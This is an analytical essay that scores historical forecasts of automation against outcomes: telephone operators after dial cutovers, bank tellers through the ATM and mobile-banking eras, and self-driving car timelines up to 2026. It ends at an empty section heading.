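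In 1940 Rose Sullivan warned of complete mechanization "in a few years", which was too soon even by a crude extrapolation. The dial share had risen by 28 percentage points in ten years, and at that rate it would have reached 100% in 1954. The last few towns converted much later than that. The warning would have been even less accurate as a forecast of jobs, because the country had about 194,000 operators in 1940 and far more by the middle of the century.

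### Slow in the country, sudden in the town

Nationally, telephone companies employed about 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a fall of 16% in a decade when the share of telephones with dial service nearly doubled. The number of operators at private switchboards rose by 18,000 over the same years, so total operator employment fell only 5%.

Individual towns had a very different experience. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the whole town usually changed to dialing in one night. AT&T had never listed the dates of these cutovers in one place, so Feigenbaum and Gross and their assistants searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for them. Local papers nearly always reported a cutover because readers had to know when to start dialing. Feigenbaum and Gross matched the dates to the complete census records for 1910 to 1940 and focused on 2,845 cities of this size, 261 of which had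 a cutover before the census of April 1940. They compared the change in each of those 261 cities from before to after its cutover with the changes in the other cities over the same years, adjusting for population.

When a town converted, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80% at once and did not recover. These women held most of the jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the loss for women operators of every age as nearly 50%, but their estimate of −0.443 is in natural logarithms, so the loss was closer to 36% (e^(−0.443) is 0.64). Older women fared better because long-distance, information and emergency calls still needed experienced operators.

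These results can be used to test the 1917 estimate that automatic equipment would cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%. The estimate gave no date and described what the equipment could do, so it counts as neither a gradual nor a fast claim. It also applied to large cities, while the 36% comes from small ones. A rough calculation for the whole country agrees fairly well with the engineers' figure. Telephone companies employed 8.4 women per million calls in 1922 and 6.1 in 1937, a fall of 28%. Going by the fitted curve, about half of Bell's telephones were dial by 1937. Bell had 79% of all telephones, so roughly two in five telephones were dial, ignoring the few that independents had converted. A saving of 70 to 80% on two-fifths of calls would reduce the number of operators per call by 28 to 32%.

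The agreement is less close than it appears, because the count of women includes clerks and because dial telephones, which were mostly in cities, may have carried more than their share of calls. The engineers still seem to have been roughly right about the labor that dial would save in handling local calls, but their figure overstated the share of operators that a typical small town would lose.

### The women who came later

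After the cutover, one of the most common first jobs for young women leaving school had disappeared. Operators quit so often that many women had held the job. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 did so at some point.

These later cohorts were about as likely to have a job as the women before them. After a cutover, the share of all young, white, American-born women who were operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The second figure has a standard error of 0.43, so its 95% range is about −0.8 to +0.9, which includes a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. According to the paper, a loss of that size can be ruled out only at just above the 10% significance level.

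The evidence on particular occupations is firmer. Among young women who were working, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Younger women were more likely to become waitresses. Based on what women in each occupation earned in 1940, the new mix of occupations paid about 1% less on average. In the 2022 version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross also found that newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by roughly 20% after a cutover. This suggests that employers were looking for these workers, and that women were not simply taking whatever jobs were left.

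Whether the adjustment was smooth depended partly on when and where the machines arrived. Young women's employment held up less well in cities that depended on manufacturing, where most of the jobs went to men, and it fell after cutovers in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

### Could turnover absorb the loss?

Unions accused AT&T of deliberately creating mass "technological unemployment". According to *Telephone Operators*, an article in ETHW, an online history of engineering, the company replied that ordinary turnover and retirement accounted for most of the lost jobs, because it did not replace women who left. The reply can't be scored as a prediction because it explains job losses that had already happened, and ETHW doesn't date it. But people who forecast gradual automation make the same argument about the future, and the operators' histories make it possible to test.

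On paper the company had a good case. Operator turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to its internal memoranda, and it knew about a cutover two or three years ahead. If 40% of the staff left each year and the exchange hired only temporary replacements, turnover alone would remove 64% of the original operators in two years and 78% in three, almost exactly the cut the engineers expected.

The calculation assumes that every operator was equally likely to leave, which was not true. If 40% left each year, fewer than one in a hundred would still be in the job after ten years. Feigenbaum and Gross found that in cities without a cutover, about 24 in a hundred were. Some may have left and come back, but more likely new recruits came and went while a core of older women stayed for a career.

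These women were hard to follow from one census to the next because most of them changed their surname when they married. The researchers used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages, to trace 27,473 operators from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940. This was fewer than one operator in five, so they weighted the sample to make up for the kinds of women who were missing. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background, mostly from the same neighborhood.

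Without a cutover, about 24 of every 100 women working as operators would still have been telephone company operators ten years later. A cutover lowered that number by about 8, or a third. About 76 would therefore have left within the decade anyway, and about 8 more left because of the machines. By this count, the company was right that turnover explained most departures.

Cutovers mainly harmed the women who had meant to stay in the job. Without a cutover, about 40 in 100 operators over 25 would still have been operators ten years later. A cutover reduced that number by 12 to 14. It also made these older women about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Operators of all ages who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The estimates probably understate the harm to women who were still operators when the cutover happened, because an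 operator counted in the 1920 census could have left years before a cutover in 1929.

In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor reported on 78 operators who had lost their jobs to dial service in two cities. A year later the telephone company had rehired 18 of them, some at exchanges in other towns. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including 10 in shops, 8 in clerical jobs and 7 on private switchboards, though many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before. The other 27, about a third, had neither been rehired nor found other work.

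## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Banks installed several hundred thousand cash machines (ATMs) and for decades employed more tellers than before, but American teller employment peaked in about 2007 and had fallen 44% by 2025. Because of the earlier growth, economists, bloggers and at least one US vice president have used the bank teller as the standard example of a job that survived automation.

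### How the machines spread

In April 1960 the New York Times ran the headline "Robot Bank Teller Is Invented" about the Bankograph, a deposit machine that IBM treats as the ancestor of the ATM. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* dates the first American cash dispenser to September 1969, at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island. According to the trade site ATM Marketplace, bankers worried that customers would dislike the machine and that it cost about $8,000 a year more than a human teller.

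The United States had about 2,000 cash machines in 1973. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1976) put the number at about 4,000 in February 1976, with roughly as many on order. The Christian Science Monitor's *Depositors banking on machines* reported only about 20,000 in 1981. Econlife (2015) gives 60,000 for 1985 and 352,000 for 2002. These last two counts imply a k of 0.22 and a spreading time of 20 years if the final number was 400,000, or a spreading time of 26 years if it was 500,000.

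By then a transaction had become cheaper for a bank at a machine than with a teller. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts the cost at 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller. Customers used each machine 1,000 to 4,000 times a week in the early 1980s, so a saving of 80 cents each time would come to between $42,000 and $166,000 a year per machine. The real saving was smaller, because people probably went to the machine more often than they would have gone to the counter. Even so, a machine cost only $30,000 to $50,000 in 1990, so a reasonable person could have expected banks to dismiss tellers in large numbers.

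### What people predicted

In an article from about 1970, Glaser reported that many banking experts expected millions of Americans to live in a "checkless" society in ten years, and later in a cashless one. Computers would credit salaries to bank accounts, and customers would pay bills by putting a plastic card into the telephone. A ten-year forecast counts as gradual, but this one was still much too early. Tellers were still cashing checks in 2026, so if the forecast meant a society with no checks at all, it was at least 46 years too early. It may have meant only that millions of people would rarely need a check, but it doesn't specify how rarely. The prediction about salaries came true.

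The best-known forecast about tellers is a 1973 New York Times report that machines might replace "up to 75 percent" of them. That figure is an upper limit, and the blog post by the software company MX (2020) that quotes it gives no year by which the change would happen. The forecast was badly wrong about how cash machines would affect employment. *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010.

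In about 1974 the New York Daily News described a Chase Manhattan branch in Grand Central Terminal where machines had replaced all the tellers, and said the teller "seems to be a vestige of a past era". The newspaper implied that automation would be fast but gave no date. It was wrong, since the country had about 500,000 tellers a decade later.

Reporters were more cautious about Citibank's program of 1977. The New York Times called it "a $50 million gamble that the consumer can be wooed and won" but did not predict the outcome. At a branch in Queens, its reporter found that most customers preferred to wait in line for a teller. Citibank went ahead, and every New York branch was to have at least two machines by the end of the year, according to Citigroup's company history. By the early 1980s the bank had spent $225 million on consumer technology, according to Time's *The Savings Revolution*.

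Customers were slow to adopt cash machines. Smith (2023), in *The Cash Machine Is Blue And Green*, credits a freak weather event with persuading them to use the machines. Banks were still trying to overcome customers' reluctance in 1985, when people who forgot their code numbers went back to the teller's window, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks Renew Effort to Quell Consumers’ Aversion to ATMs*. By 1995, Citibank's customers made about 80% of their retail transactions electronically, compared with an industry average of 55%, according to American Banker's *Citibank Ends Fees for Most Electronic and ATM Services*. Adoption followed an S-curve, so its slow start would have misled anyone trying to predict later use.

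By 1990 the usual forecast had changed direction. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cash Machines Become Mobile* told readers not to worry about displaced tellers, because more than 400,000 were still at work. That number was poor evidence, since an occupation can be large shortly before it shrinks. But the claim needed to hold until 2000 and it did, so the verdict is "not refuted". William J. Mitchell of MIT wrote in his 1994 book *City of Bits*, quoted by Elon University, that the traditional Main Street bank building had already "disintegrated", but the number of branches per person kept rising until 2009.

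### Bessen's explanation

James Bessen gave the standard explanation for why teller jobs survived cash machines. The average urban branch needed about 21 tellers before the machines and about 13 afterward. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks could open them in places that had not been worth serving, and each new branch needed tellers. Tellers also began to sell credit cards, loans and investments, which gave banks a reason to keep them when machines handled most of the cash. The economist David Autor, whom Oks quotes, gives the same explanation for 1988 to 2004, when tellers per branch fell by more than a third and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%.

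Bessen's figures show the number of tellers rising from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, but his explanation, that banks opened more branches, doesn't fully account for the increase. The average urban branch went from 21 tellers to 13, so the number of branches had to grow by 62% to keep the total constant. According to Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a column from August 2026, the number of urban branches grew by 43%. On those numbers, 100 urban branches with 2,100 tellers became 143 with 1,859, a fall of 11%. The extra tellers must have worked somewhere else, perhaps in smaller towns or at credit unions.

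Most of the increase in teller jobs also came before ATMs were common. The country added roughly 300,000 teller jobs between 1970 and 2010, about 200,000 of them by 1985, when it had only 60,000 ATMs. Over the next 17 years, the number of ATMs grew almost sixfold, while the number of tellers grew by 5%. The statement that tellers doubled while ATMs spread is therefore misleading about most of those years, although it is true of the period as a whole. The ATM and teller counts come from different sources and may not match exactly, but the difference in growth is large.

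### Machines or deregulation?

Banks had another reason to open branches. Economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist (2015), notes that many states relaxed their limits on branches, both within and across state lines, in the 1980s and 1990s. Autor also mentions deregulation. Neither says how much of the growth deregulation caused, but the figures above limit what the answer could mean for jobs.

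If cash machines caused all the growth in urban branches, the 100 branches would have kept their 2,100 tellers without them, so the machines reduced urban teller jobs by 11%. If deregulation caused all the growth, banks without the machines would have had 143 branches with 21 tellers each, or 3,003 tellers, so the reduction was 38%. If each caused half the growth, the reduction was 27%.

Cash machines probably left urban branches with fewer tellers than they would otherwise have had, however much of the growth in branches is credited to them. The calculation relies on rounded averages and assumes that the machines caused the entire drop from 21 tellers to 13. It is consistent with Bessen's main point that new branches offset a large part of the loss, but it contradicts Econlife's stronger claim that the ATM increased the number of tellers.

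### The decline since 2007

Oks reports that the United States had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Those figures match the official household survey data in *Employed full time* (2026), a series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. But 2010 was close to the peak and 2022 close to the bottom. From 2000 to 2025, the number fell by a third, from 274,000 to 183,000.

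Employers report many more tellers, partly because their survey includes part-time staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that each year's estimate also pools three years of responses, which smooths out sudden changes. The table compares the two surveys, in thousands. Its employer figures run from 2002 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*), through the peak in May 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*), to May 2023. The last figure comes from the August 2026 edition of the Bureau's career guidance page, *Tellers*.

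| Year | All tellers, from employers | Full-time tellers, from households |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 527 | 279 |
| 2007 | 608 | 342 |
| 2011 | 544 | 283 |
| 2019 | 442 | 241 |
| 2020 | 424 | 225 |
| 2023 | 341 | 163 |
| 2025 | 339 | 183 |

The household figure stays close to half of the employer figure throughout, so the two surveys show declines of similar shape but different size. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of full-time tellers fell by 51% in the household survey, while the employer figures suggest a fall of about 39%.

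According to the employers' figures, the number of tellers fell by about 3% a year between 2007 and 2025. Banks could have made that reduction without layoffs by not replacing some of the tellers who left. The bureau expects 26,800 openings a year over the next decade from replacing departing tellers, which is about 8% of the present workforce. The national decline was gradual, though hardly anyone had forecast it, but a branch that closes loses all its teller positions at once.

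### The government's outlooks

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year outlooks for individual occupations, which are easier to score than newspaper remarks because they contain numbers. In March 2012, the Bureau projected on its *Tellers* page that the number of US tellers would rise from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,300 in 2020. Its estimate for May 2020 was 423,570, so the projection was 34% too high. The pandemic explains little of the gap, since the May 2019 estimate was already 442,120.

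The bureau's economists correctly predicted that online and mobile banking would reduce demand for tellers, and noted that some areas already had plenty of banks. They expected continued growth elsewhere to make up for this, but it didn't.

Later outlooks correctly projected a fall in teller jobs but underestimated its speed. The outlook for 2016 to 2026, which CareerPlanner reproduces, projected that the number of tellers would fall by 8% from 502,700, a loss of 41,700 jobs. By 2025, a year before the period ended, about 163,500 jobs had gone, nearly four times as many. The August 2026 outlook projects a further 13% fall, to 294,500 in 2035.

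Both older outlooks predicted gradual change. They were right that turnover could cover the job losses, but their estimates of the number of jobs were far off.

### Was it the phone?

Oks argues that cash machines and smartphones affected tellers in different ways. Cash machines took over some of tellers' tasks, but banks still depended on branches. Customers kept coming in, so banks found other work for tellers. Banking apps let customers check balances, move money and deposit checks without visiting a branch. Once customers stop visiting, the branch loses its purpose, and the sales work that had kept its tellers employed disappears.

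The evidence is mostly about timing. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. Branches per head peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30%. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025, and its chief executive called the phone a "game changer". Oks's strongest evidence is that most closures came in wealthier areas, where people were more likely to adopt digital banking early. Mergers or low interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

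The timing is less clear than Oks suggests. Oks rules out the financial crisis because the number of full-time tellers was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, employers had 10% fewer tellers than four years earlier. At that time, few people were depositing checks by phone. Online banking on computers was also common by 2005, as a reader pointed out under the essay, and the number of tellers was still rising then.

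Banks also cut tellers before they closed many branches. Brookings notes that the country had slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, although about a sixth of teller jobs had gone by 2017. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* cites a Federal Reserve study that found 19% fewer branches in 2024 than in 2014. Data USA shows the number of tellers falling by 38% over the same decade. If both figures are right, the average branch lost 23% of its tellers, and closures explain only about half of the decline.

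Fewer visits would lead a bank to cut counter staff, so this doesn't refute Oks, but better cash machines may also have contributed to the decline. Marketplace (2017) attributed it to both mobile banking and new ATMs, and the bureau expects further job losses from video kiosks and machines that can issue debit cards. Oks's view that ATMs had already had their full effect on teller jobs before the decline began looks too strong.

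Three other causes deserve a hearing:

- **Mergers.** Banks that merge close branches that duplicate each other. But banks also merged in large numbers in the 1990s, while branches were multiplying, so mergers alone can't explain the turn.
- **Low interest rates.** Branches earn their keep partly by collecting cheap deposits, which are worth little to a bank that can borrow elsewhere for almost nothing. Short-term rates were near zero from late 2008 to 2015 and again from 2020 to early 2022. They passed 5% in 2023, and the decline in tellers then stopped, at least until 2025. That fits, though a recovery from the pandemic would look much the same.
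- **The pandemic.** About three-fifths of the fall between 2007 and 2023 had happened by May 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rate of loss then rose from 2.6% a year to 6.3%. Some of this was the phone again: MX reports that Citi's mobile deposits rose by 84% in the first months of the pandemic.

Mobile banking is probably the largest single cause, but none of these figures measures how much it contributed.

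### A parable that outlived its facts

In 2011 President Barack Obama cited ATMs as an example of technology that let businesses manage with fewer workers. His claim was wrong for the previous three decades, but the number of full-time tellers fell by 15% that year.

A few years later, Bessen (2015) drew the opposite lesson in *Tellers, toil and technology*, arguing that new technology was moving workers to new jobs rather than replacing them entirely. Bessen's book of the same year, *Learning by Doing*, made tellers a central example, and other economists took it up, as did bloggers. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, cited the ATM story in 2017 when he called himself a "denier" of technological job loss. In June of that year, Marketplace was already reporting that more than 100,000 teller jobs had gone in a decade.

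When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President J. D. Vance about AI and human obsolescence, Vance said that the country has more tellers today than when the ATM was created. Oks replies that it has far fewer. Neither claim is certain, because recent estimates conflict. Lewis puts the 1970 figure at just under 300,000, which is lower than the employers' figure of 339,200 for 2025 but higher than Data USA's figure of 248,195 for 2024. The American workforce has roughly doubled since 1970, so tellers are a much smaller share of it on either count.

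### Scoring a claim that was right for thirty years

A prediction in 1973 that bank tellers would survive the cash machine would have been right for more than thirty years, but a prediction in 2010 that they would go on surviving automation would have been wrong within a few years. The later prediction was much broader, since it covered any machine that might be invented afterwards. Bessen had good evidence that tellers had survived the cash machine, but many of the people who repeated his claim extended it to all future automation.

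Any judgment of a claim's accuracy therefore needs an end date as well as a start date. The Christian Science Monitor's 1990 reassurance was accurate after ten years and after seventeen, but not after thirty-five if it meant that teller jobs were safe in general.

Leaving out a date can also help pessimistic forecasts. A 75% fall from the 2007 peak would leave about 152,000 tellers. The number would reach that level in about 2050 if it kept falling at the average rate since 2007, or in the early 2080s at the slower rate in the government's latest outlook. The 1973 forecast would then look correct, about eight decades or more after it was made, and mostly because of a machine that nobody had in mind at the time.

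## Self-driving vehicles

Several companies now carry passengers in driverless cars, but these cars drive a tiny share of all miles. Some predictions about the technology have already failed, and others cannot be judged for decades because it is still spreading.

People who disagree about those predictions often mean different things by "self-driving". SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels. The transportation engineer Steven Shladover explained them in *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* (Scientific American, June 2016). A level-two car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. A level-four car needs no human backup, but it works only in certain places and conditions. A level-five car could drive anywhere at any time. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis now in service, are level four, or slightly below it if help from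 remote staff counts against them.

### The fast claims

Engineers gave impressive demonstrations of self-driving cars long before they had a product to sell. In 1995 Navlab 5, a car built at Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego. A computer did 98 or 99% of the steering over 3,000 miles while people worked the throttle and brake, according to *The long, winding road to fully automated cars*, a post on the forum MetaFilter. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported that its cars had driven more than 300,000 miles on California roads by September 2012.

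The bill allowed companies to test driverless cars with a person at the wheel. *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (Mountain View Voice, 2012) reported the first forecast below, which Google co-founder Sergey Brin made at the signing. Claims in quotation marks are the speakers' own words, and the others are paraphrases.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
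| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People could "count on one hand the number of years" until they experienced it | 2017 | Waymo, Google's former project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in commercial service | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was building the system, in 2022 |
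| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides "within 5 years" | 2021 | They provided almost none |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A commercial robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
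| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 and about 30 in 2025 |

The Brin and General Motors forecasts were each about three years too early. Brin's error is smaller on a generous reading, because in 2017 Waymo began carrying selected families around Phoenix with a test driver at the wheel, and those families did "experience" the technology. General Motors' error is larger if a limited service doesn't count, since Cruise's first paid rides covered only part of the city and ran only at night. Musk's million robotaxis are already more than five years late, and a fleet of 30 cars is far short of a million.

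Ford's promise was unusually specific. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would carry ride-hailing passengers before Ford sold any to consumers. The announcement, which appears in The Machinist's *Ford targets autonomous vehicle ride sharing 2021*, promised only level four automation, so Ford can't defend the forecast by saying it meant a car that could drive anywhere.

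These six forecasts are famous, and famous forecasts may be worse than typical ones, but a wider sample gives the same result. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) finds that none of the 18 due by 2025 came true on time. Brooks doesn't count a car that relies on remote helpers as driverless, so a more lenient judge might count one or two of the later forecasts as correct.

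Most of these forecasters were also raising money for the technology or trying to sell it, as Strether (2016) pointed out at the time on the blog Naked Capitalism. Skeptics' forecasts were easier to get right over short periods. In March 2019, Cringely correctly predicted in *Prediction 4 self driving cars won't happen this year* (2019) that Musk's timetable would not be met, but a forecast that looks only nine months ahead isn't a claim that automation would arrive gradually.

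### The gradual claims

The claims in the next table all look ten years or more ahead. "Open" means that nobody can score the claim yet.

| Who and when | Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Shladover, June 2016 | Cars that can drive in every situation will not arrive until 2075 | Open, and no such car exists |
| Car and Driver, June 2016 | "The fully automated car will never happen" | Open |
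| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Likely to hold |
| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | A driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city no earlier than 2032 | Failed by about eight years, unless remote helpers disqualify the service |
| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts no earlier than 2035 | Open |
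| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | Most US cities bar human drivers from most of their downtown no earlier than 2045 | Open |

Shladover used to tell people that level five automation would not be feasible until after 2040, and some of them repeated this as a forecast that it would arrive in 2040. In 2016 he changed the date to 2075, adding that level five could come sooner, "but not by much".

In the same article he correctly predicted level four within about ten years, which was a fast timeline, but he was wrong about where it would happen. He listed parking garages, campus shuttles, and special lanes for buses and trucks, but not taxis in ordinary city traffic, and he thought the most widespread use would be private cars driving themselves on freeways. Waymo's passenger service instead started on city streets, offered freeway trips to the public only in late 2025, and suspended them for more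 than two months from May 2026 after safety incidents. Freeways have fewer surprises than city streets, but a mistake at freeway speed is more likely to kill someone.

Car and Driver's *How We See It* (2016) predicted that cars would never be "fully automated." It argued that automated cars would need closed networks of vehicles in constant communication, and that streets with cyclists and dogs could never be closed. This reasoning was wrong, since Waymo's cars drive among cyclists and dogs without any such network. The prediction still holds only if "fully automated" means level five.

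### How Brooks scores himself

Brooks has reviewed his 2018 predictions every January without changing their original wording. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) gives the same 2028 and 2032 dates as the 2026 edition. Few forecasters in this field make their predictions so easy to check. However, his scoring has two problems.

Brooks changes the definition of "driverless" from one prediction to another. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032, and that it had arrived eight years ahead of his date. He would not mark the prediction wrong, because people at Waymo sometimes tell the cars what to do. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* counted services with remote operators after all, but only for the prediction about 50 cities, which Brooks expected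 to win even on the looser terms. The 2032 prediction has failed if the looser rule applies to both, and neither has failed if the stricter rule does. Brooks does have another point in his favor on 2032, since Waymo's stops are not quite arbitrary. It still chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own door.

The second problem is that a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. If driverless taxis had disappeared in 2023, all of these predictions would have been right. Such predictions can show that a forecaster was too pessimistic, but not that they were too optimistic. Brooks did give an end date for one event, a major city closing a sizable area to human drivers by 2031, and by mid-2026 he described that date as in grave danger.

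Brooks scored the 50-city prediction 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. But Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities in October, with 15 more "up next". To reach 50 within a year, Waymo would have to slightly more than triple its cities, and it had just about tripled them in ten months. The prediction will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than Brooks expected.

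The total also depends on how one counts cities. Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale are among the 100 biggest US cities by population, but they are also suburbs of Phoenix, where a single Waymo service area crosses city limits. Brooks counts metropolitan areas, so his total would reach 50 later than a count of every municipality where a car will stop.

### Deployment in 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 a week in early 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) puts the total for spring 2025 at over a million rides a month, or about 230,000 a week. Growth therefore slowed, with rides more than quadrupling in the first year and roughly doubling in the second.

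Waymo set a target of a million trips a week by the end of 2026. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, telling people to "expect" it. She repeated the target in February 2026, when Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

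The best evidence since then comes from California, where companies must report their rides to the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April. Weekly rides had fallen to about 288,000 in July and August, after Waymo took its cars off the freeways.

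Fleet size gives a rough guide to Waymo's ridership outside California. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown, credited to Bloomberg, of at least 3,800 cars, including more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. California thus has about 55% of the cars. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, Waymo gave about 650,000 rides a week nationwide in September. The true figure is probably lower, because Waymo had only just started service in many of the other cities.

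Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, conflicts with state data. It assumes 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco area, but California recorded 1.53 million statewide in September, the busiest month. The million-ride target can't be judged until the year ends, but Waymo would have to increase its rides by more than half in three months to meet it.

Waymo's forecasts for particular cities have also had mixed results. In February it expected to start service during 2026 in Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver. Service began in San Diego, Denver and Tampa on September 1, bringing the total to 14 cities by Waymo's count. The total had reached only 15 by the end of October, so at least two of Washington, Detroit and Las Vegas still had no service.

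The service also loses a lot of money. Other Bets, the division of Google's parent company Alphabet that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In January 2023 Brooks wrote that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability" (quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*). That prediction remains open, and the losses don't settle it, because a company opening a city a month would lose money even if its older cities made a profit.

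Tesla is far behind. In 2025 it started a service in Austin with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October 2025 Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year, then in November he said it would double. He also wanted Tesla to expand to six more metropolitan areas by then, but according to Brooks it reached none. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi still had a person either inside it or following in another car. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco at the start of 2026.

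The largest Chinese operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, is much closer to Waymo in weekly rides. Baidu reported that it passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, more than Waymo was giving each week that spring.

### A small share of the total

Lyft, the smaller of the two big American ride-hailing companies, gave 828 million rides in the US and Canada in 2024, or about 16 million a week. If Lyft has about a quarter of the market, Americans take roughly 64 million ride-hailing trips a week, and 600,000 Waymo rides would be about 1% of them.

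Waymo's share of all US driving is far smaller, at about 0.006%, or one mile in 16,500. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported that Waymo was adding 50 million driverless miles a quarter, or 200 million a year, while Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. The 0.006% figure overstates how much driving Waymo replaces, because 47.9% of its California miles in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than riders, among other possible reasons.

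A driver who gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week gives 80 rides, so 600,000 rides a week are the work of roughly 7,500 full-time drivers. This would be hard to see in national employment figures, but more than half of the rides are in California, so any effect on jobs would be concentrated there.

### Why demonstrations came long before service

Navlab 5 left 1 or 2% of the steering to a person, which amounts to 30 to 60 miles of a single trip. That is acceptable in a demonstration but not in a driverless taxi service. Automating the rest was hard partly because the remaining problems are rare, and a car has to drive an enormous distance before anyone can tell whether it handles them safely.

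Shladover gives the figures for human drivers in the United States in 2011: one fatal crash for every 3.3 million hours of driving, and one crash with an injury for every 64,000 hours. Suppose that crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per hour. The chance of driving T hours without one is

e^(-λT)

To be 95% confident that a new kind of driver is at least as safe as that, a tester needs this chance to be 5% or less, which means that

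T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For injuries, 3/λ is 192,000 hours without an injury crash, or almost 6 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. For deaths, it is about 10 million hours, or 300 million miles. Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles as of 2012, or about 10,000 hours at that speed. An average person would have had roughly a six-in-seven chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so a clean record would have shown very little about the cars' safety.

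Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that Waymo passed 300 million driverless miles in October 2026, 14 years after the California bill. Waymo kept changing its cars and software over those miles, so the total doesn't measure the performance of a single system.

Errors are also more dangerous in a self-driving car, where the kind of fault that would freeze a laptop can kill people. According to Cringely, Caterpillar had a self-driving harvester in the mid-1990s and kept it off the market only because its lawyers feared liability. Automatic elevators were also delayed until their doors were safe without an attendant, but elevators don't have to avoid cyclists or other traffic.

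Better AI has helped, but Waymo argues that it isn't enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that systems in which a single neural network turns sensor readings directly into steering commands did not meet its safety standard. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that this argument suits a company with a long head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still produce a faster route. Tesla is pursuing one, using only cameras as sensors. Tesla's record so far supports Waymo's argument, but the question is not settled.

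### One city at a time

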